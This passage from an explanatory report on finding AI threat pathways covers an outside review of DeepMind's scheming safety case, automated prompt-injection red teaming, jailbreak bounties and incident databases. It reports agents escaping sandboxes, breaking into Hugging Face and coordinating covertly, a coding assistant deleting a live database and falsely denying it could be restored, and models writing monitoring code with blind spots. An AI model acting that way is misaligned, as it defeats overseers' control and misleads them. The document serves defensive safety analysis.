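Expertise may be harder to get than time. Mylius thinks somebody who already works in system safety could learn enough STPA in a few weeks. Google has had more trouble teaching it to software engineers. Its instructors found two days too short to teach people to draw a useful control structure, partly because the seven participants had each brought an unrelated system. About half of those who registered for a later three-day workshop on the whole method turned up. Most people who attended workshops liked them but didn't go on to try STPA on their own systems.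 A company that wants to use the method should probably expect to hire somebody who has done it before.

### An outside review of Google DeepMind's safety case

In 2025, Google DeepMind published a safety case about scheming, in which an AI system covertly pursues goals its developers didn't intend. DeepMind first claimed that to cause severe harm by scheming, a misaligned model would need to be as stealthy as the most skilled humans and have situational awareness, which means knowing enough about itself and its surroundings to act on it. DeepMind then used tests to argue that Gemini 2.5 Pro lacked at least one of these abilities.

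*Lessons from External Review of DeepMind's Scheming Inability Safety Case* (Barrett, Bloomfield and colleagues, 2026) describes an attempt to find fault with this argument. Six reviewers each spent about a day a week on it for three months, about four person-months in total. They worked from published documents, except that DeepMind clarified its main claim at the start and had a chance to comment on a draft. People who write a safety case tend to look for evidence that supports it, so the reviewers set out to show that the system was unsafe.

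Barrett and colleagues found gaps between the risk categories in DeepMind's safety framework, which had separate categories for misuse, misalignment, and AI that speeds up AI research. They point out that this leaves out combinations, such as a person misusing a model that is also scheming. The framework also didn't cover harm from mistakes or from many AI systems interacting, although Shah and colleagues had discussed both in another DeepMind paper.

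The safety case's headline claim, that the model could not cause severe harm even if misaligned, was also much broader than its argument supported. The evidence concerned scheming by a model in internal use, and the reviewers couldn't tell whether "internal" meant DeepMind or all of Google, which has about 185,000 employees.

#### The reviewers' own list of pathways

Barrett and colleagues then worked out their own pathways to severe harm. In some, a model damages the safety systems meant to control its successors. It could do this deliberately, for example by writing monitoring code with a blind spot. The damage could also happen with a well-behaved model, if engineers come to rely on it so much that they no longer understand their own systems.

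Others begin with an employee's mistake. In one example, an engineer lets a coding agent change the settings of a live service. The change passes the automatic checks, a colleague approves it, and under ordinary traffic it causes a widespread failure of Google's cloud. The model needs neither stealth nor situational awareness for this, so the harm could occur even if the results of DeepMind's tests on Gemini were entirely correct.

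Another example is a safety test in a badly isolated sandbox, where an agent with internet access takes credentials and escapes. The reviewers also mention that many copies of a model might coordinate through shared resources. Their paper is dated 27 April 2026, less than three months before OpenAI's agents, which had been using the package service as a message board, broke into Hugging Face. The reviewers were writing about Google, and a long list of scenarios is likely to contain a few that come true. Still, outsiders came up with both scenarios before OpenAI's incident and without inside information.

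The reviewers also mapped the system that DeepMind's argument would need to cover. They divided it into eleven components, including the agent's software, its memory, its tools, the monitors and the people who approve its work. They concluded that DeepMind had tested only one of these, the language model itself. Memory could give a model knowledge of its surroundings that it didn't show in a single test session. A series of tool calls that each look harmless could make its behaviour hard to detect, even if the model has no special ability to conceal it.

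#### Severe harm without stealth

DeepMind's argument that a model would need exceptional stealth depends on a comparison with people. It assumed that ordinary oversight stops employees from causing severe harm, apart from the most skilled. Barrett and colleagues offer two counter-examples:

| | CrowdStrike | Knight Capital |
|---|---|---|
| Date | 19 July 2024 | 1 August 2012 |
| What went wrong | The security company sent out a faulty configuration update | The trading firm put faulty code into use |
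| Immediate effect | 8.5 million Windows systems crashed | More than four million orders went to the market in 45 minutes |
| Losses | An estimated $2 billion or more in the UK alone | More than $460 million |

In both cases, an honest mistake that nobody was trying to hide got through the normal controls and reached systems where it could do enormous damage. A misaligned model with the same access probably wouldn't need to be exceptionally stealthy to do the same.

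The examples are weaker evidence than they appear because they may not count as severe harm. Barrett and colleagues defined severe harm as losses of more than $1 billion, more than 100 deaths or thousands of casualties from one incident. Knight Capital lost less than half that sum. CrowdStrike meets their definition but might not meet DeepMind's, in which Shah and colleagues describe severe harm as serious enough to significantly harm humanity and leave the exact threshold to society.

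Both were also accidents. They show that oversight can let through a disastrous change, but a saboteur has to deliberately find such a change and get it approved. That may be harder, though a saboteur can keep trying. The counter-examples are strong evidence against the claim that ordinary oversight prevents severe harm, but weaker evidence about how much stealth a scheming model would need.

#### DeepMind's position

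Barrett and colleagues list 20 defeaters, which are specific reasons to doubt a claim or a step in a safety case, and say DeepMind had already noted 10 of them. For example, DeepMind had acknowledged that AI systems might act too fast for human overseers and that companies, to save money, might oversee them less closely than they oversee employees. DeepMind still expected the case to hold for the near future, including for immediate successors to the model within four months. The reviewers object that it didn't explain why the remaining risk was acceptable.

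The safety case lacked a full hazard analysis, but how serious that is depends on what the safety case was for. The reviewers judged it by the standard for a decision to deploy a model, but acknowledged that they couldn't tell whether DeepMind had used it to make such a decision. Google DeepMind's *Frontier Safety Framework* of September 2025 describes its capability levels for misalignment as exploratory and for illustration only. If the safety case was exploratory too, the omission is less surprising.

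DeepMind uses safety cases to make decisions. In September, Google DeepMind (2025) said it reviews them before outside launches if a model has reached a relevant capability level, and that it was extending this to large internal deployments of models with advanced AI research abilities. A new version of its *Frontier Safety Framework* (2026) came out ten days before the date on the review. According to the commentary *Google DeepMind’s Frontier Safety Framework v3.1*, the new version merges the categories for misalignment and AI research, but still relies on internal judgement, with limited accountability to outsiders. Merging the categories should make it easier to consider those two risks together, but it wouldn't by itself cover a person who misuses a scheming model.

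### Choosing between the methods

| | Cost | Expertise | Tends to miss |
|---|---|---|---|
| STRIDE and catalogues | Probably a few days for a small system | Security knowledge and an accurate diagram | Accidents, authorised changes and new techniques |
| STPA | From about 50 hours in total to five months part-time for two people | Somebody who has used STPA, with help from people who know the system | Details of attacks, and leaks that don't disturb the system's work |
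| Outside review | About four person-months for one round | Safety engineering, AI testing and AI governance | Whatever the developer doesn't disclose |

The costs are for very different systems, so they are only a rough guide. None of the methods can confirm that a pathway works in practice, which takes red teaming or a bug bounty, and none guarantees a complete list.

The same platforms are a useful test of what each method adds. A team at Anthropic that had forgotten about its feedback platforms would also have left them off its data-flow diagram, and could then have answered all six questions at every boundary it had drawn and still missed them. STPA might have done better, because analysts using it ask what happens if a control action is not provided. For the action "block this answer", that means asking where the model runs without its classifiers. An outside reviewer might have asked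 who exactly had access, as Barrett and colleagues did about "internal deployment", though Anthropic would have had to investigate to answer correctly. These comparisons are easier to make in hindsight, now that the platforms are known.

A structured method doesn't replace experienced reviewers. Barrett and colleagues each read DeepMind's safety case and wrote down their doubts before they began the structured part of the review. Together, these first notes contained many of the problems they later worked out in detail, and the reviewers with more experience of AI and safety work had spotted more of them. When the team went back to the notes at the end, it found a few significant points that the structured analysis hadn't developed. One was that a model doesn't need to be stealthy if nobody is monitoring it effectively.

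The heater company can't justify four person-months of outside review for an email assistant. It could answer the STRIDE questions first, because they take little work, and then use STPA on the few actions that could hurt somebody, such as sending repair advice. It would also be worth paying an experienced outsider to spend a day reading the description of the assistant and writing down any doubts, preferably before seeing the company's own list.

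## Finding missed pathways through attacks, reports and incidents

Accidents and attempted attacks can confirm a threat pathway that analysts predicted or reveal one they missed. However, people who look for flaws usually work under rules about what they may attack and what counts as a success, so they have little reason to look for anything else.

### What a red team may touch

When Microsoft set up its AI red team in 2018, the team mostly looked for traditional security flaws and ways to mislead older kinds of AI model. Willison describes one lesson, among others, that it later drew from testing 100 AI products, which is that plain written prompts matter more for language models than the mathematical attacks it had used on older models. In the team's example, a scammer attacks an assistant that summarises email by hiding an instruction in a message. The team might have judged that assistant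 secure if it had kept to its older methods.

The pathways a tester can find depend as much on permission as on method. A tester with only a staff login can try typed requests, the top row of the heater company's table. With no more skill, the same tester can try the second row if the company also lets them send mail to the support inbox, and the third if it lets them use a dummy plug-in.

Testers also find more when they can see more of the system. Anthropic gave government red-teamers from the US Center for AI Standards and Innovation (CAISI) and UK AISI direct access to its classifiers' scores. According to Anthropic's *Strengthening our safeguards through collaboration with US CAISI and UK AISI*, the scores helped the testers refine their attacks, and working together over a long period exposed more complex flaws than single tests could. Such access is reasonable if the aim is to find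 weaknesses, but it makes the testers' time a poor estimate of how long an outside attacker would need, since the attacker wouldn't see the scores.

### Many successes and many kinds of success

Automated red teaming produces far more attacks than people can write. In one common version, developers train a language model to write injections and reward it whenever an agent obeys one. They can then retrain the agent on the successful attacks so that it learns to ignore them. *PIPETTE* (He, Wang and colleagues, 2026) found that the tool with the most successful attacks doesn't always supply the best training material.

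They ran two attack tools, PISmith and RL-Hammer, against the small model Qwen3-4B on 560 practice tasks. PISmith succeeded on 68.75% of the tasks and collected 7,132 successful attacks, while RL-Hammer succeeded on 33.39% and collected 4,282. The team then retrained one copy of the model on each collection and attacked both copies with three methods that were not used in training. Two of these methods repeatedly rewrote an injection, making up to about 250 attempts per task. Attackers using whichever method worked best hijacked the copy trained on PISmith's larger collection in 47.5% of 40 test tasks, and the other copy in 27.5%.

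He and colleagues repeated this with a second model, Llama-3.1-8B, and a second way of retraining, supervised fine-tuning, in which the agent learns to copy what it did when nobody was attacking it. They also built their own attack tool. The table shows how many of the 40 tasks attackers hijacked in the worst case:

| Model and retraining method | Trained on RL-Hammer's attacks | Trained on PISmith's attacks | Trained on the new tool's attacks |
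|---|---|---|---|
| Qwen, reinforcement learning | 11 (27.5%) | 19 (47.5%) | 8 (20%) |
| Qwen, supervised fine-tuning | 6 (15%) | 5 (12.5%) | 1 (2.5%) |
| Llama, reinforcement learning | 10 (25%) | 11 (27.5%) | 4 (10%) |
| Llama, supervised fine-tuning | 6 (15%) | 8 (20%) | 2 (5%) |

PISmith's attacks produced the weaker defence in three of the four rows, but this is weak evidence because only the first row shows a large gap between the two older tools. In the others, they differ by one or two tasks. The Llama rows are also a poor test of whether the number of attacks matters, because PISmith and RL-Hammer collected similar numbers there (1,783 and 1,671). The retraining method made a bigger difference than the choice between those two tools. With PISmith's attacks, supervised fine-tuning left Qwen open to attack on 5 tasks instead of 19, although the model completed fewer ordinary tasks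 (53.6% instead of 60.8%).

The team chose the 40 tasks because simple attacks had already worked on them against the unprotected Qwen model, so the percentages don't estimate how often an agent would obey an injection in general.

He and colleagues think the larger collection helped less because it repeated the same few tricks. An attack tool tends to reuse whatever works, such as telling the agent that the user's task is already finished. Both tools try to encourage variety, but they measure it by differences in wording. RL-Hammer's developers reported that their tool could satisfy its variety measure by changing capitalization or adding irrelevant text.

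Suppose the heater company's testers collect 1,000 emails that hijack the assistant. Of these, 990 claim that the staff member's request is complete and give a new one. In the other ten, the instruction looks like an item on a to-do list. Training the assistant to ignore the first trick will stop 99% of the collected attacks, but a competitor who writes a to-do item will still get the price list. The 99% reflects how often the testers used each trick, which may be unrelated to which trick the competitor uses.

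The new tool earns an extra reward for new techniques. It sorts successful attacks into 32 techniques, and a language model scores how completely these explain each new attack, from 0 (not at all) to 1 (completely). The extra reward is

reward = S × (1 − E)

where *E* is that score and *S* is 1 if the attack works and 0 if it fails. A working attack with a score of 0.75 earns 0.25, while one with a score of 0.25 earns 0.75. Failed attacks earn nothing however unusual they are, so the tool gains nothing by writing nonsense. It updates its list of techniques every 25 training steps and keeps the old ones, because otherwise it could collect the reward again by returning to a trick it had abandoned.

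This tool collected 8,299 successful attacks on Qwen, the most of the three, and its attacks produced the strongest defence in every row. So a large collection is fine as long as it is varied. The reward may not fully explain the result, though, because the new tool trained on 12 tasks per step and the older ones on four, so it also saw more situations. He and his colleagues acknowledge that the tools differed in sampling, that nobody has compared the language model's scores with human judgements, and that low variety may not be the only reason for the weaker defences.

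*PISmith* also had a different purpose, which was to test defences (Yin, Geng and colleagues, 2026). One successful trick is enough to show that a defence fails, but developers shouldn't treat the number of successes as a measure of coverage. Even the new tool only looks for new ways to word an injection in text that an agent reads. It could find every one of them without revealing that the scheduling plug-in keeps copies of customers' details.

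### Anthropic's bounty for biological jailbreaks

A bug bounty pays outsiders for flaws they find, which brings in people whose ideas differ from those of the developer's own testers. Anthropic runs its bounty through HackerOne, a company that manages such programmes. The current version began on 22 May 2025, according to Anthropic's *Testing our safety defenses with a new bug bounty program* (2025), and an average of more than 100 hackers a month have taken part.

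Hackers who join Anthropic's model safety bug bounty program sign a non-disclosure agreement and get free access to a copy of Anthropic's latest model with its classifiers switched on. They try to get informative answers to eight biological questions that the classifiers should block, and an automated system grades the answers. Anthropic's February risk report gives a maximum reward of $45,000 for a novel universal jailbreak, while its *Model Safety Bug Bounty Program* (2026), dated 16 March, gives a maximum of $35,000.

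| Pathway | Could a hacker find it under these rules? |
|---|---|
| A universal jailbreak for biological questions | Yes, and it earns the most |
| A jailbreak that gets one excellent answer | Yes, for a smaller payment |
| A question split into innocent-looking parts | Probably, if the method works across the set |
| Help with chemical weapons | Only if the same jailbreak also works on the biological questions |
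| A customer's exemption from the classifiers, or a stolen access key | No, because hackers use accounts with the classifiers on |
| Stolen model weights | No |
| A platform where the classifiers aren't running | No, for the same reason as exemptions |
| An outsider's instruction in an email that an agent reads | No, because the hacker is the user |

The bounty payments fit Anthropic's premise that an attacker needs dozens of good answers. If that premise is wrong, the bounty is unlikely to reveal it, because a hacker who gets one excellent answer can earn more by making the method work on the other seven questions than by investigating how much damage the first answer could do.

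The unfiltered contractor platforms are an example of what these rules exclude. The classifiers were off on those platforms for eleven months, and for nearly all of that time hackers were being paid to get past the same kind of classifiers on a copy where they were on. However skilled the hackers were, this work would not have led them to the platforms. A contractor could perhaps have reported the problem through Anthropic's separate channel for technical flaws, including misconfigurations, but would first have had to know that the classifiers should have been running.

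Another of Anthropic's checks was better suited to this problem. Anthropic regularly sends identical test prompts to its models on Amazon's cloud, Google's cloud and its own service to verify that the classifiers block the same content everywhere. This can reveal a platform where the classifiers are off, but only if the test includes that platform. Anthropic described these checks in February without mentioning the feedback platforms, so the tests probably didn't include them.

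Anthropic also says that many of the jailbreaks it has found exploit overlapping weaknesses, so fixing the known ones may fix others that nobody has discovered. That may be right, and the overlap would be reassuring if it arises because the classifiers have only a few weaknesses. But it could also arise because hackers working on the same questions for the same reward tend to look in the same places, much as the attack tools reused their tricks. One way to test this would be to change the questions or the payments for a few months and see whether hackers report different weaknesses.

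OpenAI's public bounty has almost the opposite scope. It accepts reports of third-party text that hijacks a user's agent but excludes jailbreaks, for which OpenAI runs occasional private programmes (OpenAI, 2026). To qualify, a hijack has to work at least 50% of the time. This threshold spares staff from investigating flukes, but an email that hijacks an agent only 10% of the time is still useful to an attacker who can send dozens.

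OpenAI also requires anyone testing tools that connect through the Model Context Protocol to obey the tool owners' terms. A researcher who suspected the scheduling plug-in might therefore need its owner's permission to test it. OpenAI may reward reports outside its listed categories if the flaw leads directly to user harm and has a specific fix. This exception may be the most useful rule for finding missed pathways, because OpenAI doesn't have to name the pathway in advance.

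### Dark-web searches and old logs

Threat intelligence means collecting information about what real attackers are doing. Anthropic hires firms to search hidden parts of the internet for public jailbreaks, black markets where people sell jailbreaks, and leaked access keys, especially from organisations with exemptions. Unlike the bounty, these searches can find a stolen exemption. They also help Anthropic judge whether the bounty pays enough, since hackers have a reason to sell on a black market if they can get more there.

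By February, the searches had found no universal jailbreaks in private spaces. Anthropic says it is hard to know whether none existed or the searchers had failed to get into the right places.

Anthropic also learns from people it catches misusing its models. *Detecting and countering misuse of AI* (2026) describes operations that Anthropic disrupted between December 2025 and August 2026, including influence operations and biological misuse. In one case, according to WDBO, somebody asked Claude to support work on making a virus more harmful. Anthropic can learn from these cases without having to imagine them first, but they include only the operations it detected. A planted email that works through an honest customer's account might never look suspicious enough to be detected.

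A developer can also search its logs for misuse that its live safeguards missed. In its 2025 safeguards report, Anthropic said it planned to run slower, more powerful classifiers on past conversations to find jailbreaks. By February 2026, it had given this less priority because the results weren't "actionable enough". The volume of conversations may be part of the problem. The Next Web reports that the contractor platforms alone handled 133 million conversations. If a classifier wrongly flagged 0.1% of those, reviewers would have to check 133,000 innocent conversations.

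Old logs become more useful when developers learn of a new problem to look for. Anthropic's transcripts had contained evidence of its test incidents for months before OpenAI's disclosure prompted Anthropic to look. A search for biological jailbreaks would have missed the incidents because no user had tried to get forbidden help.

### How one company's incident reaches others

OWASP turns scattered incidents into guidance for companies that weren't involved in them. Help Net Security reports that the 2025 edition of OWASP's *State of Agentic AI Security and Governance 2.01* listed plausible threats, while the 2026 edition cites published flaws, vendors' warnings or breach reports for nearly every category of risk.

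One of the flaws was in Cursor, a coding assistant with a list of commands it can run without asking. An attacker who tampered with the assistant's environment could make an approved command run harmful code, so the approval list helped the attacker. In 2025, with no attacker involved, a coding assistant from Replit deleted a live database after being told to change nothing, then falsely claimed that nobody could restore it. An engineer at the heater company could read both cases and ask which actions the company's assistant can take without approval, and what it could delete by mistake.

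Counts of such reports are harder to interpret. According to Help Net Security, the workflow tool n8n had 57 security advisories, Claude Code had 22 and the agent platform Dify had 13. n8n isn't necessarily four times as dangerous as Dify, because more people may have examined it, or its developers may be more willing to publish what they find. A tool may also have no advisories because nobody has examined it.

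OWASP says its 2026 list of the top ten risks for language-model applications draws on thousands of incidents. The list helps companies that have time to address only a few risks, but it is unlikely to include an unusual pathway that appeared in only one incident. OWASP also publishes individual cases, though its review of April to June 2026 covers only six.

The OECD, an intergovernmental economic organisation, runs a monitor that collects news articles about AI incidents and uses AI to summarise and classify them. Its entry on Anthropic's tests, *Anthropic AI Models Breach Security During Testing, Prompting Safety Overhaul*, correctly identifies misconfigured test environments as the cause. But it lists the AI system's task as "event/anomaly detection", although the models were trying to break into systems. Someone searching by task for hacking agents could therefore miss it. The monitor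 also omits incidents that receive no news coverage.

MITRE, the non-profit behind the ATLAS catalogue, started an AI incident-sharing scheme in 2024 to collect cases that companies don't want to publicise. Organisations submit incidents, and participants receive anonymised information about them. Anonymity should make companies more willing to report, but it also makes the reports harder for others to check, and people outside the scheme may learn little from the reports.

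An incident reaches these collections only if somebody notices it, realises that an AI system was involved and decides to report it. This is much less likely for some pathways than for others. Suppose attackers use planted emails to steal price lists from 100 companies, while 20 companies install a tampered software package. If 5% of the thefts and 50% of the package attacks become public, a database will contain five thefts and ten package attacks. The thefts will look half as common as the package attacks, although they were five times as common. Such a difference in reporting is plausible because researchers often issue public warnings about bad packages, whereas the theft of a price list leaves only a log entry for a normal email.

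Laws can require companies to report some of what they know. New York's RAISE Act gives companies 72 hours to report incidents with the most capable models, and California's SB 53 gives them 15 days, according to Help Net Security. But a deadline can't help when nobody has noticed the incident, as with the contractor platforms.

Much of what outsiders know still depends on what companies choose to disclose. thezvi credits Anthropic with revealing a lot of alarming information in August that it didn't have to, though his favourable view assumes that the company isn't leaving out the worst. A company that publishes its mistakes may look less safe than a competitor that keeps quiet, which gives both a reason to publish less.

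### Protecting people who report flaws

Some people who could find missed pathways don't work for a developer or take part in its bounty. Their testing may break a developer's terms of service, so they risk losing their accounts or facing legal action. Longpre and colleagues, in *In-House Evaluation Is Not Enough* (2025), argue that developers should offer a safe harbour, a promise not to take legal action against researchers who test in good faith and follow agreed rules. They also call for:

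- reporting programmes that cover a broad range of flaws
- a standard form for flaw reports
- a way to pass a report to everyone the flaw might affect, since some jailbreaks work on several developers' models

The broad scope is especially important for finding missed pathways, because a developer that accepts only reports about its classifiers will receive few reports about other weaknesses. A safe harbour alone wouldn't change that, because researchers would still need somewhere to report problems such as a partner's website that offers the model without the classifiers.

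Developers have good reasons to be careful about what researchers publish. A working jailbreak for biological weapons could help an attacker immediately, and it might still work on another company's model after one developer fixes it. Attackers could also claim to be researchers when caught. A programme that accepts every kind of flaw will also receive many poor reports, which take staff time away from serious ones.

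Anthropic forbids bounty participants to disclose jailbreaks without its permission, even after it has fixed them. Participants also can't reveal the test questions or details of the classifiers. Secrecy about a jailbreak is easy to defend while it still works, but harder to defend once it no longer works on Claude, because other developers may have the same weakness and outsiders can't check how well the bounty is working.

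Researchers can often explain a pathway without publishing the attack. For example, the heater company can learn what to check from the sentence "an instruction in a tool's description can reach the model even if nobody uses the tool", without seeing the exact wording that worked. Software researchers commonly report a flaw privately, allow time for a fix and then publish. For biological jailbreaks, even a general description might help attackers too much, so developers may need to share those reports only with each other and with government testers.

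A company offering a safe harbour can give up only its own legal claims. If the heater company invited people to test its assistant, it could promise not to sue them, but the firm behind the scheduling plug-in could still object to tests of its service. The heater company could avoid most of this problem by giving testers a separate inbox, invented customer records and a dummy plug-in. It should also publish an address for reports from people who aren't testing anything, since a customer who receives somebody else's repair notice may be the first to notice a problem.

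## How to judge whether the list of pathways is complete

Suppose the heater company has analysed its email assistant, tested it and read about other companies' incidents, and now has a list of 36 pathways. A manager asks whether the list is complete. An engineer who says yes could be making any of three claims, and they need different evidence:

| Claim | Evidence that could support it | What could still be wrong |
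|---|---|---|
| Testers have tried every pathway on the list | A record of how often they tried each one, and with what variations | The list may be too short |
| Few pathways remain within the scope of the search | Further searches, by different people, find little that is new | All the searchers may have missed the same things |
| No important pathway lies outside that scope | A comparison of the scope with the system in actual use, outside reviews, and incidents elsewhere | The comparison may have gaps of its own |

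A team can have excellent evidence that it tested every pathway on its list but no evidence that the list is complete. For example, if the company's list contained only typed requests, a month of testing could show that testers had tried everything on it, even if the list omitted other pathways.

### What counts as trying a pathway

Pathways marked as covered can have received very different amounts of testing. The jailbreak benchmark from Maple and colleagues sorts attacks into eight categories, subdivided into 17 mechanisms, but it aims for coverage only at the category level. A developer might therefore have a result for every category without having tried every mechanism.

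Many attacks also have settings, such as the number of turns in the conversation. *Single-Configuration Attack Success Rate Is Not Enough* (2026) reports tests of two families of attack on three open models. When the researchers counted a prompt as broken if any setting worked, the success rate was 18 to 33 percentage points higher than with the best single setting. A developer who tested only one setting would have underestimated the success rate of these attacks by at least that much.

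Testing can also miss a pathway by chance, because a model can respond differently to the same prompt. If a planted instruction works 2% of the time, 20 attempts will all fail about two times in three. A 95% chance of seeing it work at least once requires about 150 attempts. Running every prompt that many times is expensive, so *Prioritizing Repeated LLM Evaluation for Hidden Failure Discovery* (2026) proposes starting with a few trials per prompt. The results are then used to predict which of the apparently safe prompts are most likely to fail, and those are tested further.

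Automated testers are inconsistent as well. In *How Reliable Are AI Attackers Against a Fixed Vulnerable Target?* (2026), a study of 400 runs, the most reliable model fully exploited the target in 85% of its runs. Even with that model, a single run would have had about a one-in-seven chance of missing the full attack.

### The chance that the next success is new

Once testers have found some working attacks, they can estimate how likely they are to find a new kind. Suppose they record 200 successful attacks on the assistant and sort them by technique, and 12 techniques appear exactly once. The Good–Turing estimate of the chance that the next success will use an unseen technique is the number of techniques seen once divided by the number of successes:

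12 / 200 = 6%

To see why, suppose you remove one of the 200 successes at random. There is a 12 in 200 chance that its technique appears in none of the other 199. The chance that the next success uses a technique not found in the existing 200 is roughly the same.

To estimate the chance of finding a new species, ecologists use a method that Alan Turing developed while breaking Enigma codes in the Second World War. *STADS* (Böhme, 2018) applied it to software testing by treating kinds of program behaviour as species. Testers who have found no errors can therefore still report the estimated chance that the next input reveals a new kind of behaviour. An error would be a new kind of behaviour, so, as *Assurances in Software Testing* (2018) explains, the chance that the next input reveals an error can't be higher than that estimate.

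The 6% is a probability, so the company can't use it to work out how many techniques remain. There could be one fairly common technique left or several hundred rare ones. The calculation also weights a harmless trick the same as one that leaks every file.

Two hundred successes are too few for a precise figure. *Why Language Models Hallucinate* (2025) cites a guarantee that, with probability at least 1 − γ, the error is no larger than

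1/N + 2.42 × √(ln(4/γ) / N)

where *N* is the number of observations. For 200 successes and 95% confidence, this is about 0.36, so the guarantee allows a true chance anywhere from zero to 42%. That is a worst case. Böhme cites another result that puts the typical error below about seven percentage points for a sample of this size, but even that is larger than the estimate itself.

Li, Hays and colleagues (2026), in *Controlling the Probability of Unknown Unknowns in Pre-Deployment Testing of AI Systems*, developed a related method and tried it on coding agents. They took about 5,000 real sessions, had a language model identify the failures, and sorted these into 538 kinds. They then simulated a developer who examines randomly chosen sessions one at a time and stops once 95% confident that the next session has a less than 10% chance of containing a new kind of failure. On average, the developer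 had to examine 3,045 sessions.

Their method stays valid if the developer checks the result after every session, unlike the simple estimate, because someone who keeps checking that estimate is likely to stop when it happens to be low. A 10% chance of a new kind of failure is still high for a widely used product. The failures in the experiment happened in ordinary use, so it doesn't show how many more an attacker could cause.

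### Comparing two teams' lists

Capture–recapture estimates how many pathways exist in total. Biologists use it to count animals by marking the ones they catch, releasing them, and checking how many of the next catch have marks. For pathways, two teams search the same system separately. If one team finds 30, the other finds 24, and 18 are on both lists, the estimated total is

30 × 24 / 18 = 40

The second team found 18 of the first team's 30 pathways, or 60%. If it also found 60% of all the pathways, there are 40 in total, since it found 24. Together the teams found 36 (30 + 24 − 18), which would leave about four to find.

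*Inferring the size of the causal universe* (2018) notes that people have used capture–recapture to estimate the number of faults in large programs, and that the simple capture–recapture formula is biased for small samples. A newer formula described in the paper gives a total of about 41 for the same numbers.

Deciding which findings count as the same pathway can matter more than the choice of formula. Suppose the company reviews the 18 matches and concludes that three of them each pair two different pathways. The overlap falls to 15, the number of known pathways rises to 39, and the estimated total rises to 48. The estimated number still missing more than doubles, from four to nine, although neither team has found anything else.

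No published work seems to use capture–recapture to estimate how many threat pathways an AI system has. The method would be easy to try, since a company would only need two groups of testers who kept separate lists.

### Why both estimates can mislead

Capture–recapture works only if the teams search independently. Suppose the assistant has 60 pathways, 40 of familiar kinds and 20 of kinds that neither team thinks to look for. The teams could easily find 30 and 24 of the familiar ones, with 18 in common. The company would then conclude that it was missing four pathways when it was missing 24.

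Testers seem to share habits. According to *STAR* (2024), testers who can attack a model however they like tend to choose familiar or easily exploited weaknesses, and rewarding them for easily identified harms can make this worse. In a red-teaming challenge described in *Guarding the Guardrails* (2025), 51% of the dialogues used impersonation or a fictional scenario, although a different kind of attack had the highest success rate. Testers may also read the same research. *Talk is (Not) Cheap* (2026) found jailbreaking in 712 papers and prompt injection in only 192.

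Choosing testers who differ helps. *HoF-Bench* (2026) tested whether AI tools could rediscover known software flaws, and found that splitting the same number of attempts among several models worked better than using one, because the models' blind spots only partly overlapped. But if one team is told to attack the inbox and the other the plug-in, their lists will hardly overlap, and the estimate of the total number of pathways will be far too high.

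Automated attack tools cause a similar problem for Good–Turing when they repeat themselves, as the tools in the PIPETTE study did. In *Attacker Diversity Reduction in Adaptive LLM Red Teaming* (2026), three runs of one such tool lost 37 to 39% of the variety in their attacks on each harmful behaviour by the twelfth round, although changes in length caused part of the decline. If the heater company's tool adds 2,000 successes, all using techniques that testers had already seen at least twice, the estimate falls from 6% to about 0.5% (12/2,200). But the company has learned only that its tool keeps using the same techniques.

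The Good–Turing figure also depends on what counts as one technique. If the company counts every instruction hidden in an email as the same technique, few techniques will appear only once. If it counts each wording separately, nearly all of them will, and the estimate will approach 100%. *Blind-Spot Mass* (Pal, Bhattacharya and Singh, 2026) found a similar effect in data from wearable sensors. Describing people's activities in more detail increased the number of distinct situations from 14 to 78, and a larger share of them had too few examples.

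Attackers who adapt are a more basic problem, because Good–Turing assumes that the next attack is another random draw from the same source as the last 200. A competitor who learns what the company has fixed will try something else. Li and colleagues' method can allow for differences between testing and real use, but only if the developer knows how much more or less common each task is in real use than in testing. Nobody knows this about an attacker's future choices. Li and colleagues write that deciding when to stop testing would be "hopeless" if the chance of a new failure could change arbitrarily between sessions.

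New techniques may also be more dangerous than their share of successful attacks suggests. *Machine Learning for Detection and Analysis of Novel LLM Jailbreaks* (2025) found that the more a jailbreak's strategy differed from those in a detector's training data, the less likely the detector was to catch it.

Neither estimate can include a pathway that the rules exclude. If testers aren't allowed to email the support inbox, they can't find the competitor's attack, whether they record 200 successes or 200,000. Two teams working under that rule would both miss it, and the formula would leave it out of the total. Such exclusions are probably common, because *Red Teaming AI Red Teaming* (2025) reports that many red teams concentrate on the model and neglect the system around it. The *International AI Safety Report 2026* warns that a red team's membership and instructions affect which risks it covers,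 and that finding no risks doesn't mean the risks are low.

### Completeness claims in a safety case

Neither estimate can show that nothing important lies outside the search, so a safety case needs another argument for this. In *Assessing confidence in frontier AI safety cases*, Barrett, Fox and colleagues (2025) provide a checklist of possible defeaters, using the example of a safety case that a model can't significantly help with cyber attacks. Among other things, they suggest adding a "completeness claim" wherever a step in the argument assumes that the developer has identified all the relevant cases.

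For example, the heater company might argue that its assistant can't leak the price list because staff approve every attachment. That argument depends on the completeness claim that prices can leak only through attachments. Once somebody writes that claim down, an engineer may notice that the assistant could also type the prices into the body of an email.

The checklist has three further checks under "completeness uncertainty":

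- Could the system's interactions with the infrastructure around it create risks?
- Could an improvement to one part have unintended effects elsewhere?
- Are the assumptions in separate safety cases compatible?

The last check would reveal a problem if the case for the email assistant relied on the payment software to reject excessive refunds, while the case for the payment software relied on the assistant never to request them. A reviewer who read only one of the cases could find it sound.

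Barrett and colleagues suggest including at least one threat that the literature doesn't discuss, since people tend to consider whatever comes to mind first. They also suggest that the team imagine its safety case has failed and ask what most likely went wrong. Colleagues who didn't build the case should then look for flaws in it, and outsiders should do the same after them. The paper cites a missile defence system in which outside reviewers found a risk of accidental launch.

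These checks can reveal omissions, but passing them all wouldn't justify much confidence that none remain. Barrett and colleagues calculated that 95% confidence in a small part of a safety case, made up of seven independent components, requires 99.3% confidence in each component (0.993⁷ ≈ 0.95). It is hard to see what evidence could make anybody that sure they hadn't overlooked something. If one component is a completeness claim that the developer is only 80% sure of, its confidence in all seven together can't exceed 80%, however strong the other six are.

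### Watching for premises that fail

Anthropic claims that the eight sabotage pathways on its February 2026 list, together with others that involve similar risk factors and that similar safeguards address, cover the "vast majority" of the relevant risk. It doesn't claim that the list is sufficient. A ninth pathway can therefore be left off the list if it resembles the other eight closely enough for the same safeguards to work.

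The report then lists the premises that its argument depends on and gives examples of what would call each into doubt. They include:

| Premise | What would call it into doubt |
|---|---|
| Anthropic's alignment audit can find dangerous goals in a model | A model that has been through an audit unexpectedly attempts a seriously misaligned action that could substantially raise the risk |
| Many forms of monitoring show what the model is doing | Anthropic deploys a new model where a listed pathway clearly applies, and fewer than 25 technical staff can meaningfully see its behaviour |
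| Safeguards outside the model still work | A new model scores above 60% on SHADE-Arena, a test of sabotage abilities |
| Progress is gradual | Anthropic fine-tunes a new model with at least five times as much reinforcement learning as the last one |
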